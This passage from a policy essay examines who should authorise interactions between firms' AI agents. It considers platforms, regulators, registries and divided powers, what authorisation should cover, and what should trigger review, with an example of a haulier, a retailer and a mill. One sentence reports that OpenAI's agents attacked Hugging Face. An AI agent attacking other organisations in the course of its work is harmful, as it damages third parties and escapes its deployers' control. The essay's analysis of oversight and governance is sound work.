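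The two hauliers each earn £60 a week by keeping their prices high. If a monitor catches them in 5 per cent of weeks, a fine has to exceed £1,200 before competing pays better, because 0.05 × £1,200 is £60. If it catches them in 1 per cent of weeks, the fine has to exceed £6,000. The monitor must also tell collusion apart from two firms responding to the same rise in the cost of diesel, or it will fine innocent firms. An exchange or online marketplace has the data and power to attempt this, and can also halt trading.

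A platform has a conflict of interest as an authoriser, because its income usually grows with traffic and it gains when each suggestion leads to more acceptances. It also answers mainly to its users, under terms that it writes, and the mill's workers are not users. The AI Act gives some operators a reason to care about downstream uses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that the operator of a general-purpose agent platform should either exclude high-risk uses, in its contracts and technically, or design for the strictest use it can foresee. Otherwise, a customer's high-risk use could subject the operator to duties it has not prepared for. The broker's rule goes further, since it holds the intermediary responsible for failing to check.

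The bigger obstacle is that the three firms have no operator. A platform carries its users' messages, but a protocol such as A2A is only a published standard. The firms' systems send messages directly to one another, so the Linux Foundation, which hosts the A2A project, cannot see or stop those messages. The firms could move to a platform, but the haulier might sell its spare space to the bakery on a different one.

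### A public regulator or registry

Nugteren comes closest to this view, though she doesn't propose licensing links. Most of her nine recommendations are for the European Commission and its AI Office. They include tests of how systems behave when they interact, joint investigations when an incident involves several providers, and staff who specialise in groups of agents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three campaign groups, in an open letter to EU leaders, asked the EU to build the capacity to check what AI companies declare about themselves.

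A regulator can demand records that no private firm would hand to another. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to require access to the most advanced models, and by November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, including how many there were and where the EU was affected. Such requests should work when one company holds the record, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the record of the bakery's flour is spread across five firms' logs. Nugteren notes that even where the Act requires reports, model makers send theirs to the AI Office and providers of high-risk systems send theirs to national authorities, so no single authority gets a full account.

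Regulators also have limited capacity to approve links between firms. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. If 10,000 firms each had three links and a review took two hours, checking each link once would take 60,000 hours, a full working year for all 36. These officials evaluate AI models and have no duty to review links between firms, but approving every link seems unrealistic with a staff of that size.

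A registry of agents could be useful without approving what they do. It could record who answers for each agent and how to reach that person in an emergency, much as internet routing registries record who may announce which addresses without approving the traffic. It would show that the haulier's planner exists, but not that a smaller water delivery led to a shift at the mill.

A public body's main advantage is accountability. The mill's workers can complain to it, take it to court and vote for the government that funds it. But it does not bear the losses from harm it fails to prevent or exchanges it blocks, and its powers end at the border. If the haulier were based abroad, the retailer's regulator might have to ask another government for help.

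### Several bodies with divided powers

Since each candidate fails at least one of the tests, some writers would split the job. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to agents that plan, carry out and judge their own work. In his design, one part writes the rules and limits for a task, another does the work within them, and a third checks the result before anything irreversible happens. He would apply the same separation to each delegation in supply chains that span several companies.

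The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its case study of cross-border payments describes a design rather than a trial. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the scheme runs on the foundation's own digital token. Participants deposit tokens, which they can lose for breaking the rules. However, a large token holder with influence over both the rules and the judgments would undo much of the separation.

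Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues apply the idea to society as a whole. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and enterprises, and want checks and balances among all four. They say this describes what such systems do and does not make them persons. Their approach assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy. It outlines how to design institutions but does not settle who would approve the haulier's offers.

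Finance already divides powers among separate bodies, and a modest version of this could suit the three firms. A trade association could write the standard for marking orders inflated by a discount. Each firm would run its own system. An independent auditor with access to all the logs would settle disputes, and a public authority would act only when outsiders were harmed. The auditor's access would solve part of the visibility problem without requiring the retailer and the haulier to show each other their costs.

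Dividing the powers causes delay and tempts each body to assume that another is watching. Divided powers work on a fast-moving network only if one body can pause it before the others finish deliberating. In the futures market, the exchange's software could do this. For the three firms, the simplest equivalent is to let any one of them return every order to its normal level for a week, before they argue about who was at fault.

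### Link, reach or effect

An authorisation also has to specify what it covers. Individual links are the easiest thing to approve, because two firms can name a link, describe it in a contract and end it. But approving only the links leaves the original problem in place, because 39 approved links can form a network that nobody approved.

Approving a level of reach would address that problem directly. For instance, a system might need permission to affect more than 20 other organisations. But nobody can count those organisations, because each firm sees only its own partners. The number is also a poor guide to harm. A weather service reaches thousands of firms and mostly does them good, while the ten electricity companies could overload a grid even if they affected other organisations only through the grid itself.

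Authorising a kind of effect works better. Existing rules already lean this way. The AI Act sorts systems by the field in which they affect people, and IMDA recommends that a person approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or far out of the ordinary, such as a delivery route twice as long as usual. The automation company Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, sorts requests to its IT staff by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent closes about 60 per cent of the requests on its own, needs an engineer's approval for 30 per cent, and doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent.

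The same questions apply to the water and flour. A mistaken discount on spare lorry space does little harm and is easy to reverse, so the planner can offer one without asking. An extra shift at the mill changes people's working hours, and extra shifts are rare enough for a manager to review each one. The mill should therefore require a person's approval before its scheduler adds a shift, whether the extra demand came from a customer, a forecast or a chain of discounts.

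This places authorisation where the effect happens, with the deployer whose system makes the final decision, and nobody has to trace the suggestion back to its source. Public rules are still needed. The mill's managers may gain from a shift that its workers don't want, so employment law, safety law and similar laws, not only the firm, should determine which effects require a human decision. Someone who can see the total, such as a grid operator, also has to set limits on effects that add up across firms.

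Wider reach could then bring extra duties without requiring separate permission. A haulier whose planner sends offers to hundreds of shops has more influence than any one of them, so rules could require it to keep fuller logs and be able to pause all its offers at once. The haulier can count its direct partners, and an auditor can check the number.

Human approval at the mill is useful only if the manager actually considers each request. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If a manager has approved all 200 shifts, taking four seconds over each, the mill has in effect given standing approval.

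### What should trigger a fresh decision

Permission that was sensible when a firm gave it can go out of date. EU law has several triggers for reviewing it. One, in the AI Act, is "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not foresee in its first assessment and that affects whether the system meets the rules. From December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before deployment, and update the assessment if relevant elements change during use. Under the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, a firm that adapts somebody else's model takes on the maker's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. This threshold is easy to check, but critics find it too broad in some cases and too narrow in others, and computing power is at best a loose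 guide to effects.

Nugteren points out that "substantial modification" assumes separate, datable changes, while agents may adapt continuously. Firms that link their systems face a related problem, because the change that matters may happen at the partner. Five triggers would cover most of what could go wrong among the three firms:

- A partner's suggestions begin to influence a new kind of decision, for example when the haulier's offers start to affect how much shelf space the water gets.
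- A partner begins to pass the effects on to a new kind of recipient, as when the haulier starts selling the space that the retailer frees.
- A partner replaces its software, for example a fixed formula with a language model that tends to accept the first offer.
- A quantity drifts too far from its level at the last decision.
- A set period, such as a year, has passed.

The retailer can detect the first and fourth triggers in its own records, and the last depends only on the date. For the second and third it would need notice from the haulier, and the data protection rule on new subcontractors is a workable model for this. The haulier would have to tell the retailer that it now resells freed space, but not who buys it. It might accept such a clause from a large customer but refuse it from a small one.

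The fourth trigger has to compare the current level with the last level a person approved, because small steps add up, as they could under the retailer's 25 per cent limit.

With too many triggers, people would again click "allow" without reading. If each link tripped one trigger a quarter, the retailer, with two links, would have eight decisions a year. A haulier that supplied 300 shops would have 1,200, so it would need to decide by type of customer and look closely only at the exceptions.

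Some changes are visible only from outside. The mill's workers might notice that their shifts follow the water delivery, or a researcher might find that prices at several firms move together. The EU's draft guidelines on incident reporting give the public and researchers no way to report suspected incidents between systems, and Nugteren recommends creating one. A well-supported report could require the firms to open their logs to an auditor and decide again whether to keep the links, even if none of their own triggers had gone off.
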